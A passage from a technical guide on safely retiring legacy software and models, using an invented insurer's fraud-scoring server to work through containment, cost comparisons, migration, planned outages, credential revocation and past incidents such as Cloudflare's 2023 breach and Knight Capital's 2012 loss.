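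In one of Sha's examples, the Boeing 777, the main flight controller was new, but the secondary controller used the control laws of the older 747, which engineers had understood for decades. The older design was a good backup because it was simple and had a long record.

The insurer could put something similar beneath its claims assistant, such as a fixed rule that holds any payout above £10,000 until a second person approves it. Engineers can test such a rule thoroughly, and it only needs to read payout amounts and place holds. It would work even if someone tricked the assistant into approving a false claim.

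A backstop needs an owner, regular tests, limited access and a stated purpose. The fraud server might be defended as one because it can also put payouts on hold, but nobody owns it or tests its holds, and its service account has far more access than it needs to place them. The insurer could quickly write down a purpose for the server, but it would still fail the other three requirements.

Engineers can describe an aircraft's motion with equations and calculate the range of conditions from which the simple controller can recover. Nobody has such equations for insurance fraud, so the payout rule limits the size of a loss but doesn't guarantee that every payment is right. Simplex guards against software faults more than against intruders. An attacker who takes over the simple controller can override the software above it, so a backstop should be harder to break into than that software, but the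 fraud server is easier to break into.

A backstop that rarely acts can also fail without anyone noticing. The insurer should send test payouts through its rule every month and confirm that the rule stops them.

### What users lose when a model goes

Retiring a component can cause losses that don't appear in a list of dependent programs. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, then restored GPT-4o after users objected. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice.

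For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 public posts with the hashtag #keep4o from August 2025 to March 2026 and used a language model to sort them by topic, reason and demand. About 40% of the posts that were clear enough to classify gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it. Of those, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship, 31% the way the model responded, 28% the lack of an equivalent alternative, and 11% personalised help or a history of working together. A post could count towards two of these reasons.

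Many users also objected to how OpenAI handled the change. Of the posts containing a demand, 46% were calls for OpenAI to explain or answer for its decisions, and 42% were requests for access to the model. Another 12% were requests for a fairer transition, such as longer notice or a better substitute.

These percentages describe a campaign, not ChatGPT's users as a whole. The posts came from 6,270 accounts, which averaged about ten posts each, and the losses are self-reported. Wu tested the reliability of only the reason categories, on a sample of 200 posts. Not everyone would count all these losses as reasons to keep the model. OpenAI had presented reduced unhealthy emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o.

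Even so, Wu usefully distinguishes releasing a newer version from replacing what people used the old one for. A new fraud model could be more accurate on average and still miss a kind of fraud that an analyst had learned to recognise from the old scores. The insurer should treat that loss as a drawback of retiring the old model and try to reduce it. But the loss doesn't justify leaving an unpatched server connected to the payments queue. The insurer can store a retired model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, without running the server.

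### Comparing the costs

A rough calculation helps with the fraud server. All the figures here are invented. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of an attack that costs the insurer £5 million:

expected yearly loss = 0.02 × £5,000,000 = £100,000

Containment cuts the expected loss to £10,000 and costs £5,000 a year. Retirement costs £150,000 once, mostly for building and testing a replacement. It removes the expected loss and saves £30,000 a year in running costs. The insurer gives up that saving every year it keeps or contains the server, so the £30,000 counts as a cost of both choices:

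keeping = £100,000 + £30,000 = £130,000 a year

containing = £10,000 + £5,000 + £30,000 = £45,000 a year

Retirement overtakes containment after 150,000 / 45,000, or about 3.3 years. It overtakes keeping the server unchanged after about 14 months.

| Total cost after | Keep | Contain | Retire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | £130,000 | £45,000 | £150,000 |
| 2 years | £260,000 | £90,000 | £150,000 |
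| 3 years | £390,000 | £135,000 | £150,000 |
| 4 years | £520,000 | £180,000 | £150,000 |
| 5 years | £650,000 | £225,000 | £150,000 |

A manager who looks only one year ahead will choose containment every time, because £45,000 is less than £150,000. After four such decisions the insurer has spent £180,000 and still has the old server. It should compare the choices over the whole period it expects to need fraud scores.

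A higher chance of attack makes retirement pay off sooner. If the yearly chance is p and containment still prevents 90% of the expected loss, the number of years until retirement overtakes containment is:

T = 150,000 / (35,000 + 500,000 × p)

| Yearly chance of attack | Expected loss when contained | Retirement overtakes containment after |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | £10,000 | 3.3 years |
| 5% | £25,000 | 2.5 years |
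| 10% | £50,000 | 1.8 years |
| 20% | £100,000 | 1.1 years |

Even if nobody attacked the server, retiring it would pay off after 4.3 years, because the insurer would save the cost of running and containing it. That saving may grow over time. The UK government's *Guidance on the Legacy IT Risk Assessment Framework* lists higher maintenance costs and trouble connecting to newer systems among the problems of old systems.

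The 90% is probably the least certain figure. If containment prevents only half the expected loss, retirement overtakes it after 1.8 years, even at the original 2% chance of attack. Other changes favour containment. If the replacement costs £400,000, retirement takes almost nine years to pay off. If analysts lose £20,000 worth of time each year without the old scores, it takes six years. This calculation leaves out the replacement's own risk.

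Containment costs £5,000 a year and prevents £90,000 of expected loss, so it would be worth paying for even if the yearly chance of attack were only a little above 0.1%. The insurer should therefore contain the server immediately, whatever it decides about retirement.

An expected loss of £100,000 a year can also make the risk look smaller than it is. The insurer loses nothing in most years, but a successful attack would cost it £5 million. At 2% a year, the chance of at least one such attack in ten years is about 18%. An insurer that couldn't survive a £5 million loss should be willing to pay more to avoid it than these averages suggest.

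### Containing the fraud server

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends dividing the network so that an intruder in an old system can't easily move to others. For unsupported applications, it rates this measure as moderately difficult to set up but cheap, with little effect on users. It also recommends turning off unneeded functions, removing old accounts, keeping more logs and switching systems off when nobody needs them.

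For the fraud server, the insurer could take these steps:

1. Allow connections only from the orchestrator, and from the batch job until the insurer retires it.
2. Stop the server from opening connections to anything except the claims database and the payments queue, so that an intruder can't easily send data out.
3. Remove the service account's unneeded permissions, starting with the right to edit other programs.
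4. Put a small proxy in front of the server to check each caller's credential, since the server doesn't.
5. Log every request, and alert staff to unfamiliar callers or unusually large reads from the claims database.
6. Once the batch job has gone, switch the server off outside working hours.

If claims handlers work from eight to six on weekdays, the server needs to run for only 50 of the 168 hours in a week. Switching it off for the other 70% of the week removes the hours when staff are least likely to notice an attack, but it won't reduce the chance of attack by 70%, because an intruder can wait until morning. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that old hardware may not start again after a shutdown, so the insurer should rehearse a restart before relying on this step.

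The agency calls all such measures temporary and says replacement is the only long-term solution. Containment can't remove the access a component needs for its work. The fraud server has to read customers' claims to score them, so an attacker who gets in through the orchestrator could still read them.

Limiting an attack's spread does not protect the data inside an old system, as a breach at the shipping company Maersk illustrates. On 11 November 2026, Maersk disclosed that someone had gained access to a local legacy system, inherited from an earlier acquisition, and extracted data. In a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Maersk Reveals Data Breach as Extortion Group Demands $5m*, Maersk said the incident was isolated to that system. It had found no sign that the breach affected its other systems or the customer and partner systems that connect to them.

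Maersk itself claimed that the spread was limited, and it did so while the investigation was still open. The attackers' account is no more reliable, because they want money. According to PortNews' *Maersk confirms data theft amid $5m hacker demand*, an extortion group called WhiteArmor says it took about 100 GB of data, including 29,297 driver records, many with readable passwords. Maersk replied that the system stores passwords in protected form and that the attackers had obtained single-use codes, which have expired. Maersk had not verified the group's figures.

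If Maersk is right about the spread, the attackers never got beyond the old system, but they still took data from it. Maersk's published comments don't describe how it had separated the system from the rest of its network, so the case can't show which containment measures work.

### Exceptions with an expiry date

Containing the fraud server means letting an unsupported program run, which probably breaks the insurer's own security rules. An exception is written permission to break such a rule. It should name the component, the rule it breaks, the reason, the containment measures, the owner and the manager who accepts the risk. It also needs an expiry date and a statement of what happens on that date.

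The insurer might let the fraud server run until 30 June 2027, while engineers build its replacement. The firewall rule that lets the orchestrator connect to the server would expire on the same day. The owner would get warnings 90 and 30 days beforehand, and only a more senior manager could grant an extension, after reviewing the costs again. A deadline is easy to postpone if nothing happens automatically when it passes, as Microsoft did with its 2016 signing key.

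An exception should end early if someone publishes a serious flaw in the server's software, or if a caller that the containment rules should have blocked appears in the logs. In either case, the reasoning behind the June date no longer holds.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has published a useful model for dated duties. Its Binding Operational Directive 26-02, of 5 February 2026, covers edge devices, such as routers and firewalls at the boundary of a network, that their makers no longer support. CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), a fact sheet it released with the FBI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, confirms that the directive binds only federal civilian agencies. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA shifts federal cyber security landscape with sweeping mandate* gives the deadlines:

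| Deadline | What agencies must do |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Update unsupported software to a supported version, if one exists and the update won't harm a critical function |
| 5 May 2026 | Report every device they have that is on CISA's list of unsupported devices |
| 5 February 2027 | Decommission listed devices whose support ends by that date, and widen the inventory to all edge devices that are unsupported or will be within a year |
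| 5 August 2027 | Decommission all the unsupported edge devices they have identified |
| 5 February 2028 | Have a continuous process for finding such devices and removing them before support ends |

The directive also covers network hardware and hosted services that contractors run for agencies. It excludes industrial control equipment and services bought through FedRAMP, the government's approval scheme for cloud products. It would not cover a fraud server deep inside a network, even at a federal agency. But Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices* (2026) quotes CISA's broader view that unsupported devices don't belong anywhere on federal networks.

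The insurer can take the duties in the same order: make the easy updates, list what is left, remove the known problems, remove the rest, and keep looking for more. CISA official Nick Andersen said the first 12 months were meant to give agencies time for a thorough inventory, and that many would need to buy new devices, according to Federal News Network's *CISA tells agencies to identify, upgrade unsupported edge devices* (2026). CISA's device list isn't public and covers the products most common in government, so the insurer can't use it.

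Deadlines don't guarantee the work gets done. CISA tracks agencies' progress with the White House budget office, but it doesn't fine agencies that miss its deadlines. GAO's *Internet of Things* (2026), an audit report to Congress, examined a separate rule that required agencies to complete inventories of their networked devices by September 2024. Two years after that deadline, 15 of 22 agencies had an inventory, and only seven had met all the inventory requirements. Agencies blamed technical problems, a lack of resources and competing priorities. The insurer should therefore set aside staff and money when it sets a date.

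Deadlines can also vary with risk. In June 2026 CISA issued another directive, 26-04, which bases the time allowed for fixing a flaw on the flaw's risk (Smith, 2026, *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*). The insurer could similarly allow a year for an old reporting tool with no sensitive access, but only a few months for the fraud server.

To set such dates in advance, the insurer needs to know when support for each product will end. Suppliers often announce this on a web page or in an email, and someone has to copy it into the inventory. The standards body OASIS is developing OpenEoX, a common machine-readable format for end-of-support dates, which CISA lists among the resources in its fact sheet. If suppliers adopt it, the insurer's inventory software could read the dates automatically and warn an owner a year before support ends.

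OpenEoX can only help with products whose suppliers publish an end-of-support date. Nobody outside the insurer will publish one for its fraud model or batch script, so the insurer has to set those dates itself, and bring them forward if the last person who understands the code decides to leave.

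## Moving users and programs off the old component

The fraud server's exception runs out on 30 June 2027, so by then the orchestrator has to get its scores from a replacement. The batch job needs no replacement, but somebody may still read its score file. The insurer can take these steps for both:

1. List the dependents, using the network flows, the code search and the permissions on the shared folder.
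2. Announce a firm date, and name someone who will help each dependent move.
3. Run the old and new servers side by side on the same claims.
4. Compare their answers claim by claim.
5. Shift real traffic to the new server in stages, with the old one ready to take it back.
6. Switch the old component off for short planned periods, to expose dependents that nobody listed.

Google recommends that the team removing the old system also do most of the work of moving people off it. That team gets better with each move, whereas other teams see a deadline without help as extra work imposed on them. Google also advises that warnings tell people exactly what to do and reach them months in advance.

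### How late people move

The best evidence on how people respond to such an announcement comes from rented AI models. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched GitHub for commits (saved code changes) that replaced models or interfaces retired by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Kim found 22,555 commits in 17,703 repositories and matched 5,139 of the commits to an official retirement. For 3,933 of those, the shutdown date had passed by the time of the study, so Kim could check whether the change came before or after it.

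Keyword searches also pick up irrelevant commits, so two graduate researchers read a sample of 300, with 50 from before shutdown and 50 from after for each provider. They agreed that 62% moved away from the retired model. The rest updated lists of models, moved to the retired model, or only mentioned it.

Genuine moves were rarer among the commits from before a shutdown, so the raw count made developers look more punctual than they were. Kim corrected for this by weighting each group by its share of genuine moves. A simplified version shows the effect. Of every 100 commits, 72 came after shutdown and 28 before. If 75% of the later ones and 42% of the earlier ones were genuine (both rates are invented), about 54 and 12 would remain:

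share after shutdown = 54 / (54 + 12) = 82%

Kim's own estimate is also 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 84%. The median commit came 39 days after shutdown.

Of the 82% of genuine moves that came after the shutdown date, the two readers classed 40% as repairs, 45% as planned changes with no mention of a failure, and 14% as tidying of model lists. Recorded repairs after a shutdown therefore made up roughly a third of all genuine moves (40% of 82%). The true share could be higher, because a commit message may leave out the failure. Kim's abstract equates moving after the shutdown date with moving after the application had started failing, but the sample doesn't support that. Some applications were probably idle, and some developers may have stopped using the model earlier and cleaned up the code later.

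In 94% of cases the developers edited source code, not just a settings file or documentation. Kim concludes that they had written the model's name into the program itself. Most had to change the name in only one or two files, but 26% had to change it in three or more. The insurer can make its next move easier by keeping the fraud server's address in a single setting.

Using a gateway or similar layer made little difference to whether developers migrated on time. In applications that already sent their calls through one, 70% of the migration commits came after shutdown, compared with 72% in other applications. Experience didn't help much either. Among 85 repositories that went through more than one retirement, the share of late changes was 73% both the first time and afterwards.

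Kim's data come from public repositories and include only commits that name the retired model. Companies may manage their private code better. On the other hand, the data omit broken programs that nobody repaired, because those programs have no such commit.

### Notice periods

Longer notice was associated with earlier moves in Kim's data. OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, and only 13% or 14% of the moves came after shutdown (the paper gives both figures). For Anthropic models with 60 to 76 days' notice, the share ranged from 79% to 97%.

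Across only 13 retirements, Kim reports a rank correlation of −0.53 between notice and late moves, with a p-value of 0.06. Much of this correlation seems to come from the longest notice periods. Among the 11 retirements in Kim's table with less than a year's notice, it works out at only about −0.3, and one OpenAI model with 183 days' notice still had 97% of its moves after shutdown. The Assistants API also differs from the others because developers had to rewrite code rather than just change a name, which may have made them plan ahead.

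Kim also analysed individual commits and got a p-value below 0.001, but the evidence is much weaker than that suggests. All the commits for one retirement had the same notice period, so extra commits add little evidence about the effect of notice.

A firm date may also matter. Google moved the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 31 March to 1 June 2026, and Kim found no rush of changes around either date. But after three of Anthropic's firm deadlines, the weekly number of changes rose to 25 times its earlier level. Kim can't tell whether the movable date caused the difference. *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) reports that OpenAI shut down older versions of GPT-4 and o1 on 23 October 2026. This larger case can now be studied, but Kim had to leave it out because the shutdown was still pending.

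A long notice period leaves the insurer's old server open to attack throughout. Containing the server first makes a notice period of several months easier to accept.

The notice also has to reach the right person. OpenAI emails customers who are actively using a model, but Kim points out that the account may belong to a contractor. Running a program once a year may not count as active use. Kim suggests putting a warning in the model's responses, where the program can log it. The insurer could add the warning with the proxy in front of its fraud server.

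### Failures that nobody sees

A program can lose its model without anyone noticing. OpenAI doesn't redirect requests for a retired model to its successor, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). But many programs catch the resulting error and substitute something else so that users don't see a crash.

Kim's readers found silent failures of this kind in 14 of 180 genuine moves, or 8%. In some, users saw an apologetic chat message, an empty result or demonstration data. One program that identified dog breeds returned "Golden Retriever" every time. The real rate is probably higher, since a failure that nobody notices doesn't lead to a repair.

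Suppose the insurer's orchestrator records a fraud score of 0 whenever the server doesn't respond. A score of 0 means no sign of fraud, so the agent would draft a settlement for every claim. No requests would crash, so a dashboard that counts crashed requests wouldn't show the failure.

The safest remedy is to change the orchestrator so that it holds a claim when it has no score. The insurer can also detect the problem in several ways:

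- Send an invented claim with obvious signs of fraud through the orchestrator every hour, and alert staff if the score is low. A test sent straight to the server would miss a fault in the orchestrator.
- Store the name and version of the model with every score, and alert staff when they are missing.
- Compare the number of scores the orchestrator used with the number of answers the server logged.
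- Look for a sudden run of identical scores.

### Running the two servers side by side

While the two servers run side by side, the orchestrator sends each claim to both but acts only on the old server's score. The new server's account should not have access to the payments queue yet, or it could put payouts on hold too.

Suppose the results for 10,000 claims are:

| | New server: hold | New server: pay |
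|---|---|---|
| Old server: hold | 160 | 40 |
| Old server: pay | 40 | 9,760 |

Each server would hold 200 payouts, so a report that compared only the totals would show no difference. But the two servers would treat 80 claims differently, and a fraud investigator should read all of them. The most urgent are the 40 that only the old server would hold, because with the new server, the insurer would pay them. If 30 of those are staged water leaks, the new model is missing a type of fraud.

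Developers seem to rarely make such comparisons. Only 4.5% of the commit messages in Kim's data mention an evaluation or regression tests, which check that a change hasn't made results worse.

The side-by-side period needs an agreed end, or it can become a reason to keep the old server for good. TechTarget suggests deciding in advance what evidence will show that people no longer need to check the old system. For the insurer, the evidence might be two months in which investigators find no fraud that only the old server caught.

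The new server can then decide 5% of claims, followed by 25%, 50% and finally all of them. Assigning claims by claim number keeps each claim with the same server if a handler reopens it. At the 5% stage, the new server decides 500 of every 10,000 claims and holds about 10. Those claims are enough to reveal a crash or a missing permission, but too few to judge how well the server catches fraud.

### When another model uses the old scores

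The program that reads the score file may be another model, for example one the pricing team built that uses last night's fraud score as a feature. Stopping the batch job would then remove one of that model's inputs, and the model can fail even when it passes every test on stored data.

*FORTE* (Arun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest removes features from the models that rank its content. Each day, the FORTE system takes stored examples, scrambles one feature at a time and measures how much worse the model performs. It then scrambles groups of apparently unimportant features together. Engineers retrain the model without the groups that are the best candidates for removal and test the new versions on live traffic.

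Testing groups is necessary because features overlap. If two features carry the same information, a model may work without either one but not without both. Pinterest scrambled 189 groups of features that had each looked harmless. Adding up their separate effects predicted a 6.55% improvement in one measure of accuracy, but scrambling them all together improved it by only 3.08%. For another measure, the separate effects added up to a 10.7% loss, but scrambling the groups together produced a 2.0% gain.

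Even the joint tests didn't establish how many features Pinterest could safely remove from a search model. It considered removing 32, 48 or 59 of the model's 111 features. All three versions passed the tests on stored data, with accuracy changing by at most 0.0011. On live traffic, a secondary measure was worse with 59 features removed, so Pinterest removed 48. Arun and colleagues don't name that measure or give the size of the change, and because there were several measures, one could have worsened by chance. Stopping at 48 was still sensible, because removing another 11 features would have saved little.

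Other causes of failure include changes in the data, a new version of the model arriving before the test ends, and other models that use the same feature. After a successful test, Pinterest stops models from loading the feature, then hides it from people reading the data, stops adding it to datasets, and finally stops logging it. The insurer could similarly keep producing the score file for a while after the pricing team retrains its model without it.

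### How long to watch for a rare job

The steps so far deal with the users and programs the insurer knows about. To find others, it can keep watching the server's connections, but it has to decide for how long.

Suppose a job runs once every T days, on a date that nobody knows, and the logs cover w days. If every date is equally likely, the chance of missing the job is:

P(miss) = 1 − w / T, or zero if w is at least T

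For a yearly job and 90 days of logs:

P(miss) = 1 − 90 / 365 = 0.753, or about 75%

With 400 days of logs the chance is zero, and there are 35 days to spare in case the job runs late.

| Job runs every | 30 days of logs | 90 days | 180 days | 400 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91 days | 67% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 365 days | 92% | 75% | 51% | 0% |
| 730 days | 96% | 88% | 75% | 45% |

A short period of logs is much more likely to miss a job when several jobs run rarely. If four jobs each run once a year on unrelated dates, 90 days of logs would catch all four only about 0.4% of the time.

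Many yearly jobs run near the end of the calendar or financial year, so 90 days of logs that include December and January are more likely to contain them than 90 days of logs from the summer.

The insurer would have had to start logging by 26 May 2026 to have 400 days of logs by 30 June 2027. If it started later, it should ask the finance and compliance teams what they run once a year and search the code again, rather than leave the server running just to complete the 400 days.

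### How Google and Meta find unused code

Google and Meta worked on a similar problem before the recent growth of AI agents, and both automated much of the work. Google's internal programs write a log entry whenever they run. Google's Sensenmann project uses these entries to find recently used programs, marks them and every library they depend on as alive, and proposes deleting the rest (Norman, 2023). In Norman's example, the unused program had last run over a year earlier.

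Test runs don't count as use. Google's testing system keeps testing old libraries whether or not any real program needs them, so counting those runs would prevent dead code from ever being deleted. Sensenmann keeps or deletes a library and its test together. A separate list protects programs that run where Google can't log them. The insurer should likewise ignore automatic health checks when it looks for users of the fraud server.

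Meta's *automating data removal* (2023) describes SCARF, a system that deletes unused types of data. SCARF searches the code for references to the data and counts how often working systems read it, excluding backups. If it finds no use, it notifies the responsible team and waits. It then blocks all reading and writing for a trial period, so that any hidden user gets an error while the data still exists. If nobody objects, SCARF deletes the data. It doesn't require the team's approval, because getting millions of approvals would be impractical.

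A single reference in an old debugging script prevents deletion, even if nobody runs the script. Programs can also refer to code or data in ways that automatic analysis misses, so SCARF searches for plain-text names as well. In the five years to October 2023, it deleted more than 100 million lines of code, but Meta's *Automating dead code cleanup* (2023) reports that some wrong deletions reached working systems.

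Some cases need a person's judgement. Meta's *automating product deprecation* (2023) gives the example of an interface that still receives one request a day, and leaves the decision about removing it to the business. It also argues that if a feature is needed only once every few years, rebuilding it each time is usually better than maintaining it in between. The insurer could rebuild a report that runs every two years in the same way, instead of watching for it.

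### Planned outages

Meta's trial period is a form of planned outage, in which engineers switch something off to see who complains. Google's teams often announce several outages of increasing length in the weeks and months before a shutdown, and say these often reveal dependents they didn't know about.

GitHub (2026) scheduled brief outages of its AI model service for 16 and 23 July 2026, before closing it on 30 July. A year earlier, GitHub (2025) had moved customers to a new cache, which stores files to speed up later jobs, but warned that some third-party tools might still use the old one. It scheduled a four-hour outage of the old cache, then an eight-hour one a week later.

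A more gradual plan applied to runners, programs that carry out automated jobs on customers' machines. GitHub (2026) scheduled these four-hour outages for outdated runners:

| Week beginning | Days with an outage | What GitHub planned to block |
|---|---|---|
| 24 August 2026 | 1 | Registering an outdated runner |
| 31 August | 2 | Registering |
| 7 September | 3 | Registering on all three days, and running jobs on one |
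| 14 September | 3 | Registering and running jobs |

GitHub planned to make both blocks permanent on 25 September. Starting with registration warns people gently, because existing runners keep working. But all nine outages ran from 11 a.m. to 3 p.m. US Eastern time, so a nightly job could have missed every one.

The insurer's outages therefore need to cover two in the morning as well as office hours, and to last long enough to take effect. Microsoft's *Exchange Online EWS, Your Time is Almost Up* (2026) said the company might run "scream tests" of this kind on an old interface to its email service. A developer commented that an application could still use the interface more than an hour after she had switched it off. A Microsoft employee replied that this was unexpected, but that a block usually takes 15 to 30 minutes to work because of stored settings. A ten-minute outage could therefore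 end before it affected any program.

Another commenter asked whether a disruption to Apple's mail program had been an unannounced test. The insurer can avoid this confusion by announcing each outage and returning an error that names the old component and a person to contact.

When the insurer stops the batch job, it should also rename the score file. If the last file stays in place under its old name, readers will keep using the same scores and may not notice for weeks.

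A planned outage is too dangerous if it could cause irreversible harm, or if the engineers aren't sure they can switch the component back on, as with an old server that might not restart. Shutting off the fraud server could cause irreversible harm as long as the orchestrator treats a missing score as 0, since the insurer may not recover money it has paid to a fraudster. An outage is also unwise when the people who could respond are asleep, so the 2 a.m. test needs staff on duty.

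In those cases, the insurer can switch off a copy of the system instead, or block one caller at a time while the others continue. It can also set the firewall to allow every connection but record the ones it would have blocked. The last method is the safest, but it finds only programs that connect during the test, and it won't show whether their owners can manage without the old server.

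## Revoking access, shutting down and removing what remains

Suppose the insurer's planned outages have revealed no more users, and the insurer now uses the new fraud server for every claim. The old server's exception expires on 30 June 2027, so the insurer should stop that server about a month earlier. If something goes wrong in June, engineers can then restart it without asking for a new exception.

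### The shutdown sequence

| Date in 2027 | Step | Why it comes at this point | Sign that it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May | Freeze changes to the server and its permissions | Every change makes the inventory and access graph less reliable, and the later steps depend on both | Someone installs a new version or grants a permission after 4 May |
| 11 May | Block new callers | The list of dependents can't grow while engineers work through it | The server answers a caller that isn't on the list |
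| 18 May | Remove the right to put payouts on hold | The new server places the holds now, and write access can do the most damage | The old account changes a payout |
| 25 May | Revoke credentials and grants on both sides | The server is still running, so its logins should start to fail where engineers can see them | The old account logs in anywhere |
| 1 June | Stop the server and delete its entry in the cluster scheduler | It can no longer do useful work, so stopping it should change nothing | The process comes back after a restart |
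| 1 to 30 June | Keep the files for a rollback | A fault in the new server may take a month-end to appear | Engineers can't restore the server in a rehearsal, or 30 June passes without a decision |
| From 1 July | Delete | Nobody can undo this step | A copy turns up, or an old credential works |

Revoking a server's access before shutting it down is safer than revoking it afterwards. Once the server has stopped, nobody has much reason to look at its account again, and a thief with a copy of the password can still log in. Revoking first also exposes any other program that uses the same account, because that program starts to fail while engineers are watching.

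"Both sides" means the program that holds a credential and the service that accepts it. Deleting the fraud server's settings file would leave its database account open, just as Context.ai's users still had valid grants in Google after the company closed its servers. In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, Shanti Greene of the software company AnswerRocket advises revoking an agent's keys on the provider's own platform. Will Pocknell of the technology firm Insight describes an easily missed case in which an agent with a Microsoft identity has access to Google Cloud because of a trust setting on Google's side. That setting has to be removed too.

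For the fraud server, the list includes the database account, the permission on the payments queue, the credentials that callers present to the proxy and the firewall rules in both directions. If the batch job is gone, its account on the shared drive should be removed too.

A rollback should never restore the old credentials. If the insurer needs the server again in June, engineers can give it a new account that can only read claims, and staff can place holds by hand.

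This sequence is for a planned shutdown. If an intruder already controls the server, the insurer should disconnect it from the network and revoke its credentials immediately, and preserve the logs and the contents of its memory before switching it off.

### Why revoked access can keep working

Revocation may not take effect immediately, because some services check access tokens without contacting the issuer. A service can ask the issuer whether a token is still valid, or it can check the token's signature and expiry time itself. The local check is faster and still works when the issuer is down, but a service that relies on it will keep accepting a revoked token until the token expires.

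Suppose a program gets a 60-minute token at 09:59, and an administrator revokes the underlying grant at 10:00. The program can't get another token. The one it already has still works for:

remaining time = lifetime − age at revocation = 60 − 1 = 59 minutes

It therefore works until 10:59, and so does any stolen copy of it. The delay depends on how the receiving service checks and how long tokens last:

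| How the service checks a token issued at 09:59 | Latest time it works |
|---|---|
| Asks the issuer on every request | About 10:00 |
| Asks the issuer, then reuses the answer for 5 minutes | About 10:05 |
| Checks locally, with 5-minute tokens | 10:04 |
| Checks locally, with 60-minute tokens | 10:59 |

Five-minute tokens end access sooner than one-hour tokens, but programs have to request them 12 times as often and stop working soon after the issuer does. After revocation, access can also last a little longer than the token's lifetime, because some services accept a token for a few minutes after it expires, in case their clocks are wrong, and an issuer that runs on several machines needs time to update them all.

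Like tokens, open database connections can delay the loss of access. Many databases check a password only when a program connects, so a connection that the fraud server opened on 24 May could still be reading claims on 26 May. After disabling the account, the engineer also has to end its open connections.

An administrator who can't wait for the tokens to expire can block the program's network access or replace the key that signs them. Replacing the key invalidates every token it signed, including those of programs that should keep running. The insurer leaves a week between revoking the credentials and stopping the server, which is more than enough time for a 60-minute token to expire. It would also have been enough for the Actor tokens that Microsoft's services used, which lasted 24 hours and couldn't be revoked.

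### The four credentials Cloudflare did not replace

Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up websites, suffered a break-in in 2023 because it had failed to replace four stolen credentials. On 18 October, an intruder at Okta, which manages logins for other companies, obtained thousands of Cloudflare's credentials. Cloudflare meant to replace them all, but *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* (Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas) reports that it missed one service token and three service accounts because staff wrongly believed they were unused.

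The token gave remote access to Cloudflare's Atlassian software, including its internal wiki and bug database. One account had administrator rights over the bug database, and another could reach the source code. The last account belonged to an AWS environment that Cloudflare had separated from its main network and customer data.

The attacker began testing the credentials on 14 November and got into the wiki and bug database the next day. On 16 November the attacker used the administrator account to create a new account that looked like an ordinary employee's, to get back in if Cloudflare removed the stolen account. On 22 November the attacker installed Sliver, a program for controlling a computer remotely, on the Atlassian server. Over the next day the attacker viewed 120 of Cloudflare's 11,904 code repositories and copied 76 of them to that server.

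An automated alert reached the security team at 16:00 on 23 November. The team disabled the stolen administrator account at 16:35 and the invented employee's account at 17:23. The intruder's last known activity was at 10:44 the next morning, about 18 hours after the team disabled the first account, and the team removed Sliver at 11:59. Disabling a credential doesn't undo what an intruder has already set up with it, so the insurer should also look for accounts, programs and permissions that the fraud server's account created.

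Cloudflare found no sign that the attacker had reached customer data or its global network, which it credits to its internal barriers. It sells products of that kind, but CrowdStrike, the security firm it hired to investigate, found nothing that Cloudflare had missed. Staff still replaced more than 5,000 production credentials, examined 4,893 systems and reinstalled the software on every machine in the global network. They also replaced equipment in a Brazilian data centre that the attacker had failed to enter.

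Believing that a credential is unused is a good reason to revoke it. If a program still depends on it, the program will fail and its owner will complain, which is usually better than leaving the credential for an attacker to use. The main exception is an emergency account, which the insurer should test with its owner before removing.

### How Knight Capital's old code came back

Unused code can be as dangerous as an unused credential, as the trading firm Knight Capital found on 1 August 2012. The best account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings. The order attributes the incident to Power Peg, a trading feature that Knight had once used and then abandoned, whereas Sculley and colleagues described the cause as experimental code.

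Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller orders and used a counter to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would keep sending orders even when the customer's order had been filled, but this did no harm as long as nothing called the code.

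In July 2012 Knight wrote code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused its flag, a yes-or-no setting that determined which code the servers ran. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the technician's work, and Knight's procedures didn't require anyone to.

Before the market opened on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag still activated Power Peg, so the server kept sending orders to the market long after it had filled each customer's request. Knight's staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers. Orders were still arriving with the flag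 set, so those servers began running Power Peg too.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades. Knight lost more than $460 million on shares it had not meant to buy or sell.

Old code was only part of the cause. Knight lacked a control that compared orders leaving the system with those entering it, and it had no clear rule for when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The SEC also found that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the loss. But the missed server would probably have done far less damage if Knight had deleted Power Peg in 2003 or given the new feature its own flag.

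The rollback is especially relevant to the insurer. Removing the new code returned the seven servers to an earlier state, but the orders reaching them had changed. By June 2027 the orchestrator may likewise send requests formatted for the new fraud server, which the old server could misread. Engineers should rehearse the rollback with the current orchestrator, using invented claims. They should also count the server's copies. If it runs on four machines, they have to stop four processes, and the deletion record should list all four.

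### What a stopped server leaves behind

| What remains | Where it may be | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model files | Server disks, the model registry, engineers' laptops | Delete them, except for any copy that the insurer decides to archive |
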